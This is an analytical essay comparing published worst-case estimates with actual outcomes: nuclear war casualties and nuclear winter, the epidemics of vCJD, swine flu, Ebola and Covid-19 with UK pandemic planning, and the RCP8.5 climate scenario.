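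| The 2,000 warheads in the scenario, by area destroyed | 2.3 billion |
| Only the 400 in or near cities, by area destroyed | 310 million |

The 310 million figure is not a forecast either. It overstates deaths by assuming that all 400 warheads hit separate areas as crowded as Hiroshima. But it also leaves out any deaths from the other 1,600 warheads, although more than 900 of them explode at or near the ground and would throw up radioactive fallout.

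Scaling by blast also leaves out fire. Heat spreads over a surface instead of filling a volume, so in clear air its reach grows roughly as the square root of the yield. Postol calculated that a one-megaton bomb might start fires across 450 square kilometres, about 40 times the area that burned in Hiroshima, while blast scaling gives less than 20 times. He thought counting fire could raise the deaths from such large bombs two to four times, though he called the outer edge of the fire zone highly speculative. Frankel and colleagues, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, concluded that assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of a nuclear conflict. An analyst who corrects arsenal arithmetic for exaggeration can easily end up with an estimate that is too low.

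### The cobalt bomb

Ordinary nuclear weapons are an inefficient way to kill everyone because nobody designed them for that. In February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described on American radio a weapon that would be better suited to it. If engineers surrounded a hydrogen bomb with cobalt, neutrons from the explosion would turn the metal into cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of just over five years. Ordinary fallout loses most of its strength within weeks, so people can shelter until the worst is over, but few could stay sheltered long enough for cobalt-60 to decay.

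Szilard estimated that about 50 tonnes of neutrons could kill everybody. Those neutrons would make roughly 3,000 tonnes of cobalt-60, or about six grams per square kilometre of the globe. Someone who stayed outdoors for a year on ground with that much cobalt-60 would receive several times the dose that kills half the people who receive it all at once.

The calculation depends on spreading the cobalt evenly, much as the swimming pool figure depends on giving every lungful of water to a different person. Wind and rain deposit real fallout in patches, and walls and soil block much of the radiation. No country is known to have deployed such a weapon, and a weapon that endangers its owner's own population has little military use. But Szilard's example shows that the harm today's arsenals can do is limited partly by what governments have chosen to build.

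### Nuclear winter

Most of the deaths in the largest modern estimates come from hunger. A 1975 American study considered a worst case of up to 10,000 megatons but overlooked the smoke from burning cities, which may be the deadliest consequence of a nuclear war. Scientists began to model that smoke in the early 1980s, and some found that it could darken and cool the whole planet, an effect they called nuclear winter.

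For a nuclear winter, warheads have to start large fires, and the fires have to produce a great deal of soot. Enough of the soot has to reach the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot then blocks sunlight for years, crops fail in the cold, and people starve.

The best-known death tolls are those of Xia's team, which includes Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The review *Extinction of the human species* quotes their headline figures: more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Four of their cases show how the toll changes with the size of the attack:

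| Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Reducing the attack from 4,400 warheads to 500, a cut of almost nine-tenths, only halves the famine. Assuming that half the arsenal stays unused therefore changes estimates of the famine much less than it changes estimates of how many people an arsenal could kill. The number of cities that burn has a far larger effect on the famine.

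The largest figure rests on several pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that all 4,400 warheads hit cities and set them alight, that 150 million tonnes of soot enter the upper atmosphere, and that international food trade stops. It also assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops and that nobody produces food in unconventional ways, such as by growing seaweed. *Research project idea* (MichaelA, 2023) warns that readers of such scenarios may overlook how unlikely it is that many individually plausible estimates are all true at once, and compares this to rolling ten dice and getting ten ones. The odds against that are about 60 million to one. But the steps in a nuclear war are not independent like dice rolls, since a war that burned thousands of urban targets would probably also wreck ports and the grain trade.

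Estimates differ first on how many warheads would hit cities. For a war between the United States and Russia, the National Academies assumed 400 in or near cities, less than a tenth of Xia's 4,400. For India and Pakistan, they assumed 150 warheads of 20 kilotons, with only 20 in or near cities, compared with 100 to 500 in the cases Xia's team studied. The Academies gave no probability for any scenario and said the real number of warheads could be more than double theirs. Countries could also change a policy of sparing cities more easily than they could change their arsenals.

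### How much soot, and how high

The National Academies break the production of soot into four factors:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

In the 1983 paper that introduced nuclear winter, Richard Turco and colleagues assumed that fires would cover 230,000 square kilometres of cities and suburbs, with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They assumed that half the fuel would burn and that 3.4 percent of what burned would become smoke that stayed in the air. This gives 117 million tonnes of smoke, about 30 percent of it soot.

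Each factor is uncertain. A detailed survey of American cities found 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and using 15 instead of 30 would halve the smoke. Brian Toon, who works with Robock, and his colleagues used a baseline of about 11 tonnes of fuel per person. Other researchers found 3 to 38 tonnes per person in Washington, DC, depending on the district.

The type of fire matters too. In a firestorm, separate fires merge, draw in air from all sides, burn nearly everything and send up a tall column of smoke. Analysts concluded from the bombing raids of the Second World War that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, and little wind. Hiroshima had just about enough fuel, but the average American city has about half as much. The National Academies knew of no climate study that had applied these criteria, and found that most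 assume a firestorm after every detonation. That assumption errs toward more smoke, though it is unclear by how much. Postol argued that even sprawling American cities could burn in much the same way, and wind-driven wildfires have also sent smoke into the stratosphere.

The effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the smoke rises. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere in about a week, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. According to the National Academies, smoke that rose only two to four kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate in one set of simulations.

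A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged Robock's group on this step. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, 2018), they simulated the fire instead of assuming how high its smoke would rise. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed below the weather systems. Global temperatures changed only slightly and briefly, mainly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

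In 2019, Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a lightly built American suburb, stopped the fire after 40 minutes, and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Reisner's team answered that denser fuel would not necessarily produce a nuclear winter, because it runs short of oxygen and burns slowly.

Robock's group seems to be right about the duration and the moisture. In Hamburg in 1943, the firestorm peaked two to three hours after the bombing, and the National Academies report that condensing water can lift a plume by several kilometres. The argument about fuel is unresolved, and the Academies say that fire models don't capture the effect of oxygen shortages well. The Los Alamos simulation covers only a regional war, so it can't rule out a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia.

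The models predict that sunlight warms soot high in the atmosphere, which heats the air around it and makes the soot rise further. Wildfires offer a partial test of this. In early 2020, satellites and other instruments tracked smoke from Australian bushfires as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres. Researchers had already seen the same effect after Canadian fires in 2017, which lofted about 6,000 tons of soot. The largest nuclear scenario has 25,000 times as much, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. The fires confirm that soot can lift itself, but they don't show how much of it a burning city would send up.

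The Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and didn't choose between the two groups. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well, and that the greatest uncertainties are in the fires, the emissions and how people would respond. Both groups accept that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world severely, but they disagree about how much would get there.

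Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects the laboratories of having an interest in the answer, but grants that neither side is politically neutral. Possible bias is a reason for the groups to test their models on the same cases, as the Academies recommend, but it can't show which model is right. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

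### From failed crops to deaths

The last step depends on what people do with the food that remains. Xia's team calculated how much each person would have if the whole world shared it equally, wasted none at home, and ate the grain that now goes to animals. With 47 million tonnes of soot, it would be about 2,400 calories a day in the second year, above the team's minimum of about 1,900. In principle nobody would have to starve, but the same amount of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food if trade stopped and habits didn't change.

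With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would be about 1,100 calories a day for each person. Even if governments gave full rations to as many people as possible, more than two-fifths of humanity, roughly 3 billion people, would get no food. How people share food would therefore determine almost the entire death toll in the smaller case, but much less of it in the larger one.

Some omissions could make the 5.3 billion figure too low. The National Academies want better research on shortages of fresh water and on how crops would respond to the stronger ultraviolet light that would reach the ground if smoke damaged the ozone layer. The figure is therefore not a strict upper bound, even though many of its assumptions are pessimistic, but it can still serve as a planning case. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* uses the 150-million-tonne case but describes it as only one of a range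 of possible outcomes.

### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

A generous upper bound rules out extinction by blast. A one-megaton bomb knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. If all 12,500 warheads were that powerful, their blast areas never overlapped, and everyone inside those areas died, the deaths would be confined to 1.9 million square kilometres, or 1.3 percent of the world's land.

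The same method can't rule out fallout. A one-megaton explosion at ground level can cover about 8,000 square kilometres with fallout strong enough to deliver a fatal dose within hours. Multiplied by 12,500, that area equals two-thirds of the world's land. More realistic assumptions make the danger much smaller. Warheads that explode high in the air, as they would over most cities, produce little local fallout. Fallout from neighbouring targets overlaps, and it decays enough within weeks for people to leave their shelters. All the detonations in the Academies' scenarios are north of the equator, so much of the southern hemisphere would escape the worst of the fallout.

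The remaining threats are cold and hunger. Even in the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, some farming would continue near the equator and in the south. Xia's team found that Australia's output of major crops and fish would be about a quarter higher than normal in the second year. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked with Robock on nuclear winter, estimated the chance of human extinction in such a case at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species* likewise considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

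Some people argue that even estimates like Oman's exaggerate the danger. One version of the argument multiplies a 1.3 percent chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war by a 4 percent chance that the world then can't produce enough food, and by a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage leads to extinction. The result is about a 1 in 2 billion chance of extinction a year. Averaging it with a much lower figure from the record of past wars brings it down to about 6 in a trillion.

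The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species. A lifespan of about a million years implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an average year. Using that figure here assumes that extinction is no more likely during a global famine than in any other year. The final figure also leaves almost no room for model error. If there is a 1 percent chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10 million a year, the total rises to about 1 in a billion a year, more than 150 times the original figure.

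Forecasters give much higher numbers. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) put the chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2050 at about 1 in 10,000. The median for specialists was about 1 in 800. These figures deserve caution too, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on events this rare, and people find it hard to tell one in ten thousand from one in ten million. The evidence supports calling extinction unlikely fairly well, but not any particular probability.

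It also applies only to present arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a new arms race could produce far more. The United States spent about a tenth of its national income on its armed forces in the 1950s and has spent about a thirtieth in recent years. If it spent a tenth again and put half of that into missiles costing 50 to 100 million dollars each, it could buy 15,000 to 30,000 a year, and each could carry several warheads. Governments could also build weapons that produce longer-lasting fallout, as Szilard described.

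A low chance that nuclear war would directly cause extinction does not limit its other harms. A war that destroyed several major powers could end the cooperation that keeps other dangers in check, and a government facing defeat might also release biological weapons. These effects are even harder to model than the effects of burning cities, and estimates of direct extinction leave most of them out.

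## Epidemics: published worst cases compared with what happened

Governments publish worst cases for epidemics every few years and then record how many people fall ill and die, so these estimates can be compared with actual counts, unlike estimates of deaths in a nuclear war. In three well-known examples, the top figure was between about 50 and 760 times the eventual count. In a fourth, the eventual count was more than a thousand times Britain's official worst case for a new infectious disease. These comparisons need care because people's response to an epidemic changes the count.

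### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) spread through British cattle in the 1980s, and many people ate infected beef before the government got it out of the food supply. In 1996 researchers identified a new and fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), in a group of young patients, and they soon traced it to BSE.

In 2000, epidemiologists at Oxford estimated that vCJD would kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain. One of them, Roy Anderson, later told Prospect that they had not known how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to appear. Not knowing the delay helps explain the wide range, because a small early count is consistent with both a small and a large final total. Suppose doctors have seen 80 cases. If half the people who will ever develop the disease have already done so, the final total is 160. If the disease usually takes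 many decades to appear, and only one in 1,700 of those people has developed it so far, the total is 136,000.

Another team, at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, expected a few thousand deaths at most. Its model allowed for millions of infections only if the average incubation period was longer than a human life, in which case nearly everyone infected would die of something else first. Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* compared this with another group's estimate of "closer to 136,000", presenting the top of the Oxford range as the estimate.

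In 2002, researchers at Imperial College London calculated that between 110 and 150,000 people could die if BSE had also got into sheep. Their leader, Neil Ferguson, said they had not tried to work out how likely that was, according to Farmers Weekly's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*. Nobody has since found BSE in the British flock.

Cases of vCJD fell from 28 in 2000 to 17 in 2002, and the Imperial group cut its forecast to between 40 and 100 further deaths. Times Higher Education reported that Britain had recorded 129 cases by then, and that seven of those patients were still alive. The total is now 178, so roughly 56 more people died, which is within the new range.

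In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) estimate an average incubation period of about 12 years for people with the genotype shared by nearly all tested patients. People with other genotypes may incubate the disease for longer. One such patient died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely exposure, and Britain has had no cases since. Roberts and colleagues estimate a 48 percent chance that there will never be another case, and project about 65 more on deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

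Some doubt remains because surveys of stored appendixes found abnormal prion protein, a sign of possible infection, in about one in 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean roughly 17,000 to 34,000 people across the UK. But researchers also found the protein in appendixes from before 1980 and in people born after 1996, so BSE may not be the cause. A 2010 forecast that assumed many silent carriers would pass the disease on gave a median of 390 future cases, with a 95 percent range of 84 to 3,000, but only a handful have followed.

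The response to the 2000 estimate can't explain why the toll was so low, because the people at risk had already eaten the meat and doctors had no cure. The top figure was too high because it depended on an incubation period far longer than the real one, though epidemiologists couldn't yet rule out one that long in 2000.

### Swine flu

In April 2009, a new influenza virus appeared in Mexico, where early reports listed 149 deaths among 878 cases, or about one in six. The first reports of an epidemic usually overstate the death rate because they miss most of the mild cases. Outside Mexico, the virus soon looked much less dangerous.

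Britain's existing plan for pandemic influenza assumed that, in the worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5 percent of those people would die, or 750,000 deaths. On 16 July 2009 the government published milder assumptions for the new virus. Up to 30 percent of the population, or 19 million people, might fall ill, and up to 0.35 percent of them might die, or about 65,000 people. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the independent review of the British response, describes how this figure was later revised. In September ministers lowered the fatality rate to 0.1 percent, which cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths. In October they lowered the share falling ill to 12 percent and the worst case to 1,000 further deaths. By 18 March 2010, 457 people had died.

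The July assumptions about the number of people ill and the proportion of them who would die were both too high, and the errors multiplied. Williams (2010) gives 800,000 people ill, about one twenty-fourth of the number assumed. Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis (2009), in *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza*, estimated 26 deaths per 100,000 cases in England, against 350 in the July scenario. The two sources evidently count cases differently, since combining their figures would imply that the scenario overstated deaths by even more than the actual 142-fold. Many infected people had mild symptoms or none, and many others were already immune, so the modellers had no reliable case count by which to divide the deaths.

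England's Chief Medical Officer told journalists that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning and was not a prediction. Some reported it that way, but Hine found that many people still thought the government had predicted 65,000 deaths. Several of the people she interviewed also objected that combining the most pessimistic value of every quantity made the scenario extremely unlikely, as critics had said of chemical risk assessments. Hine thought the phrase "reasonable worst case" wrongly suggested a fairly likely outcome, and recommended that officials reconsider it.

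Once the first wave had passed, the government's modellers could forecast the second very accurately, but officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still concentrating on planning assumptions. The public therefore saw a series of worst-case figures, each lower than the last, and no estimate of what was likely to happen. Hine recommended publishing the forecasts regularly, which would also have made any single alarming figure less newsworthy.

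The public health response probably explains little of the gap between the worst case and what happened. Vaccination began on 21 October, and by the end of November the government's advisers agreed that the pandemic had effectively peaked. Antiviral drugs and school closures may have slowed the first wave, but Hine found no definite proof that they did.

The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the 65,000 figure "far too pessimistic". That was true of it as a forecast, but local officials used it in August to check whether each region could cope with that many deaths, and every region had a plan to do so. Hine judged the whole response proportionate, although the government had ordered 132 million doses of vaccine, enough for two per person. The government later negotiated to accept just under 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from one manufacturer. Hine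 advised that in a future pandemic ministers should choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely one while watching for signs of change.

### Ebola

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa, and the number in Liberia was doubling every 15 to 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected the epidemic using a spreadsheet model built at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the model, a patient in hospital infected 0.02 other people a day, a patient at home with precautions such as safe burial infected 0.03, and a patient at home without them infected 0.3.

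In the model, patients were infectious for about six days, and each patient without precautions infected an average of 1.8 others in that time. About 82 percent of Liberian patients were in that group at first, so the average for all patients was about 1.5 and the epidemic grew. If 70 percent were in hospital or taking precautions at home, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would die out.

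The model projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. Meltzer and colleagues multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million. They derived the 2.5 by comparing the model's figure for hospital beds in use on a single day with experts' estimates of the actual number.

To project Ebola infections through 20 January 2015, Meltzer and colleagues extended the trend at the time rather than setting each quantity to its worst value. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, nevertheless called the result a worst-case scenario. Meltzer and colleagues suggested limiting such projections to about three months, but this one ended nearly five months after their last data. At the model's rate of growth, the extra 55 days multiplied the projected total about eightfold.

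According to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), the model had projected 226,000 cases in Liberia by 27 December, before any correction for under-reporting. This was 28 times the 8,012 cases the country reported. For Sierra Leone, the same model, also assuming no change, projected 7,600 cases, and the count was 9,409. Trends can get worse, as they did in Sierra Leone, so a projection of current trends is not an upper bound.

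CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that the earlier figures had shown what could happen if nobody acted to slow the spread. By then governments and aid agencies had opened treatment units, and communities had changed how they buried the dead. It is harder to establish how much of the gap these changes explain. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, compared 23,000 projected cases in Liberia by 31 October with 6,525 reported ones. They estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the difference. Community care and safer burials must account for some of the rest. But the 2,244 figure came from the model that had produced the projection, so it can't show whether that model was too pessimistic.

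The projection may have encouraged the response, but it didn't start it. Meltzer and colleagues noted that the US government and international organisations had already announced more help. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports a total of more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths in the three worst-affected countries.

### Comparing a no-action scenario with an outcome after action

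CDC projected what would happen if nobody acted. Once people acted, a low final count could not show whether the projection had been right. An official who claims to have saved as many people as the difference between the projection and the final count is assuming that the projection was accurate.

One better test is to compare the projection with cases reported before the response had time to work. In the first half of September 2014, CDC's model was within 9 percent of the reported cases in both countries, so it described the early growth well. Analysts can also check the inputs separately, or compare the outcome with a scenario that includes the action people took. They can do both for Covid-19 in Britain.

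On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals tried to slow the virus. The team left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, so its projections were not upper bounds. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. By July 2024 there had been more than 235,000 COVID-19 deaths in the UK. That figure comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2024), a polemical source, but it is close to the number of death certificates that mention the disease.

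The projection of 510,000 deaths was for a single unchecked epidemic, whereas the 235,000 recorded deaths occurred over more than four years that included lockdowns, vaccines and new variants. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the projection was about twice too high.

The no-action figure of 510,000 deaths depends mainly on how many people would catch the virus and what share of them would die. Antibody surveys in England in the summer of 2020 implied that about 0.9 percent of infected people died. The government's own worst case assumed that 80 percent of the population would be infected. In a population of 65 million, that would have meant about 470,000 deaths, so 510,000 was a reasonable figure for a population that carried on as normal.

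In June 2020 Imperial researchers estimated that 500,000 people in the UK would have died by early May without any interventions, and that the measures had prevented 470,000 of those deaths, as Pulse reported. With so many people dying, many others would have stayed at home without an order, so the 470,000 probably includes some deaths that voluntary caution would have prevented anyway.

The March report, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, also included scenarios in which the government acted. If each infected person infects 2.6 others, its table gives 550,000 deaths with no action and between 12,000 and 120,000 over two years with various packages of measures. Britain passed 120,000 deaths within a year. The government didn't follow any of the packages exactly, and more infectious variants appeared, but comparing the actual toll with these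 scenarios is fairer than comparing it with the do-nothing figure. By this standard, the Imperial team was too optimistic.

Governments can be slow to respond even when they know of a severe worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population might be infected, but still failed to act with enough urgency. It called February 2020 "a lost month".

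### A worst case of 200 deaths

British officials had also prepared for the pandemic with a worst case that was far too mild. Before 2020, the government's confidential risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new disease. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lists the deaths in each:

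| Year of assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The low figure came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. In 2013 an expert committee described an outbreak on that scale as "likely" and "probable", and said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The Department of Health then used the SARS outbreak as its reasonable worst case, treating an event its advisers expected as the limit of what it had to plan for.

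The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza figure of 820,000 took no account of any response, while the 2019 figure of 200 for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The influenza figure is thousands of times larger, but part of that difference came from these assumptions rather than from how dangerous the diseases were.

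Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had assumed that influenza could stand in for every pandemic, so they gave too little thought to what a different disease would require, such as large-scale testing and contact tracing. They also treated the deaths in the influenza scenario as unavoidable and planned to cope with them rather than prevent them. She rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

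Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the staff to work through many scenarios for each risk. She argued that planners should use good risk assessments to decide what capabilities the country needs, then adapt those capabilities quickly to events. This is a reasonable defence of having few scenarios, but adding one to Britain's two would have covered the gap between them, in which a new disease spreads as widely as influenza.

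Britain's influenza scenario was severe enough, with 820,000 deaths, more than three times the Covid-19 toll. The problem was that Britain had hardly considered how to stop a pandemic.

Hine had complained that a worst case was too extreme and that people misread it, while Hallett complained that planners had relied on too few scenarios. Officials can avoid both problems more easily if they publish several scenarios and state the assumptions behind each. Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst cases, assess a wider range of possibilities, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one. She also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood. That would help with improbable but severe dangers, although planners still need some idea of likelihood to choose among them.

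The government had begun to change its approach before Hallett reported. It had asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods, and in 2021 the Academy recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. Hallett welcomed this but found that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the rest of the Academy's advice. In January 2025 the government formally responded to her report and published a new public risk register, which still builds each entry around one reasonable worst case. That autumn it held a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus.

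The table below lists the main projections with the conditions they assumed and the outcomes.

| Projection | Condition assumed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| vCJD, 2000: 63 to 136,000 deaths in Britain | For the top figure, an incubation period of many decades | 178 UK cases, none since 2016 |
| vCJD, 2003: 40 to 100 further deaths | Incubation periods consistent with the falling number of cases | About 56 further deaths |
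| Swine flu, July 2009: up to 65,000 UK deaths | 30% of people fall ill and 0.35% of them die | 457 deaths |
| Ebola, September 2014: 226,000 cases in Liberia by 27 December | No added response or change in behaviour | 8,012 reported cases |
| Ebola, September 2014: 7,600 cases in Sierra Leone by 27 December | No added response or change in behaviour | 9,409 reported cases |
| Ebola, September 2014: 1.4 million cases in both countries by 20 January 2015 | No added response, and 2.5 true cases for each reported one | Just over 28,000 reported cases by November 2015, including Guinea |
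| Covid-19, March 2020: 510,000 deaths in Great Britain | No measures and no voluntary caution | More than 235,000 UK deaths by July 2024, after lockdowns and vaccines |
| Covid-19, March 2020: 12,000 to 120,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years | Packages of measures, with each case otherwise infecting 2.6 others | More than 120,000 UK deaths within a year |
| New infectious disease, 2019: 200 UK deaths | Contact tracing controls the outbreak | More than 235,000 UK deaths from Covid-19 by July 2024 |

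## Climate change: how a high-end scenario came to be read as the expected future

Epidemiologists could compare their projections with case counts within months, but climate projections run to 2100, so people can misread them for years before observations reveal the mistake. The best-known example is RCP8.5, a 2011 scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Its developers meant it to represent the upper end of the published scenarios. Over the next decade, many scientists, planners and journalists came to treat it as the future to expect if governments did nothing about climate change.

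### What RCP8.5 was for

The climate of 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit. Nobody knows how much that will be, so energy modellers give climate modellers a few alternative scenarios to simulate. A full climate model takes a lot of computing time, so groups around the world run the same small set of scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, then draws on the results.

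After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, explains that this was too soon for energy modellers to develop full storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The researchers therefore chose four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) for the climate models and planned to add the storylines later. The number in a pathway's name, such as RCP8.5, is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heating from human activity in watts per square metre. The storylines arrived in 2017, about five years late.

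*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described the highest of the four scenarios, which combined a large population with slow income growth, modest improvements in technology and energy efficiency, and no climate policy. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster), the world's CO₂ emissions would triple by 2100 in this scenario and its coal use would grow fivefold. Vehicles would run on fuel made from coal once the oil ran out.

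RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, and about 40 other scenarios had similar forcing. But researchers chose which scenarios to publish, so these are not a random sample of possible futures. If a modeller had published ten more coal-heavy scenarios, RCP8.5 would have ranked at a lower percentile without being any more likely to happen.

With a typical climate response, RCP8.5 leads to about 4.9°C of warming above late-nineteenth-century levels by 2100. In EPA's terms, this resembles a high-end estimate. A maximal-damage scenario would also need the strongest possible climate response. Even a 95th-percentile response would raise warming to 6.5°C.

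Climate modellers had good reason to want such a scenario. The climate varies from year to year without any human influence, which can hide the effects of moderate emissions in a simulation. Very high emissions make the human effect easier to detect.

Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gives two more examples in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026). The IPCC wanted to describe a world 3°C or 4°C warmer by averaging the models that reached those temperatures, but enough models reached them only under the highest scenario. Ice-sheet modellers found that their models melted Greenland more slowly than in reality, even with RCP8.5's forcing. Schmidt argues that when a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated forcing may give a more likely result. That seems reasonable for exploring the risk, though nobody can be sure the two errors cancel out.

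None of these uses requires RCP8.5 to be likely.

### How the label changed

In their 2011 paper, Riahi and his colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was near the top of a range of business-as-usual scenarios, but many readers thought it was the only one. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

The choice of the four pathways made this misreading easy. RCP8.5 was the only one without climate policy, so a researcher who wanted to show what policy could achieve would naturally compare it with one of the others. The scientists who planned the RCPs warned against this comparison in 2010. The four pathways came from different models with different assumptions about population and technology, so the gap between two of them doesn't measure the effect of policy.

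Hausfather found that "hundreds" of papers called RCP8.5 business as usual. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against climate regulation, writes in its *RCP8.5* that the scenario and its successor underpinned "tens of thousands" of studies. But the second figure includes studies that used the scenarios legitimately, so it can't show how many researchers misread them.

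In 2021 Chris Field, a former IPCC co-chair, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that it "remains 100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies. Pielke (2026) quotes them in *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* as evidence of how far the error had spread. Their description was partly correct, because the scenario did leave out climate policy. But most people take "business as usual" to mean what will happen if things carry on as they are, and by 2021 many countries had climate policies.

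The misreading also spread beyond research. Schmidt writes that banks and consultants used the newer projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed one pathway was the most likely.

When the storylines came out in 2017, energy modellers built a successor called SSP5-8.5. They kept the forcing of 8.5 but changed almost all the assumptions behind it. The population peaked in 2050, and the economy grew very fast. Only one of the five storylines could produce emissions this high, and a middle-of-the-road storyline without climate policy reached a forcing of only about 6.5. Keeping the forcing the same helped climate modellers compare new results with old ones, but it made the scenario look like a more natural endpoint than it was.

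### The dispute over emissions

Until the early 2010s, global emissions roughly followed RCP8.5. They then grew more slowly, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5's expansion of coal was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked fellow climate researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

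Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised the use of RCP8.5, blamed climate research more broadly. *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) compares much of that research to an excellent weather forecast for Mars given to somebody planning a picnic on Earth.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 by arguing that it closely matched the total CO₂ that people had emitted so far. This was a reasonable argument, because warming depends mainly on total emissions rather than on those of any single year. But two emissions paths can diverge for years before their totals differ much. Suppose one world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ every year, while another starts at 40 billion and emits 1.5 percent more each year. After 15 years, the second world has emitted only 11 percent more in total. After 80 years, its annual emissions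 are more than three times as high as the first world's. The match in 2020 was therefore a fair reason to use RCP8.5 for the next few decades, but weak evidence about 2100.

Estimates of the likelihood of such high emissions also differed widely. In his 2019 article, Hausfather cited a survey of energy experts who gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance, assuming no climate policy. He also cited a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 35 percent.

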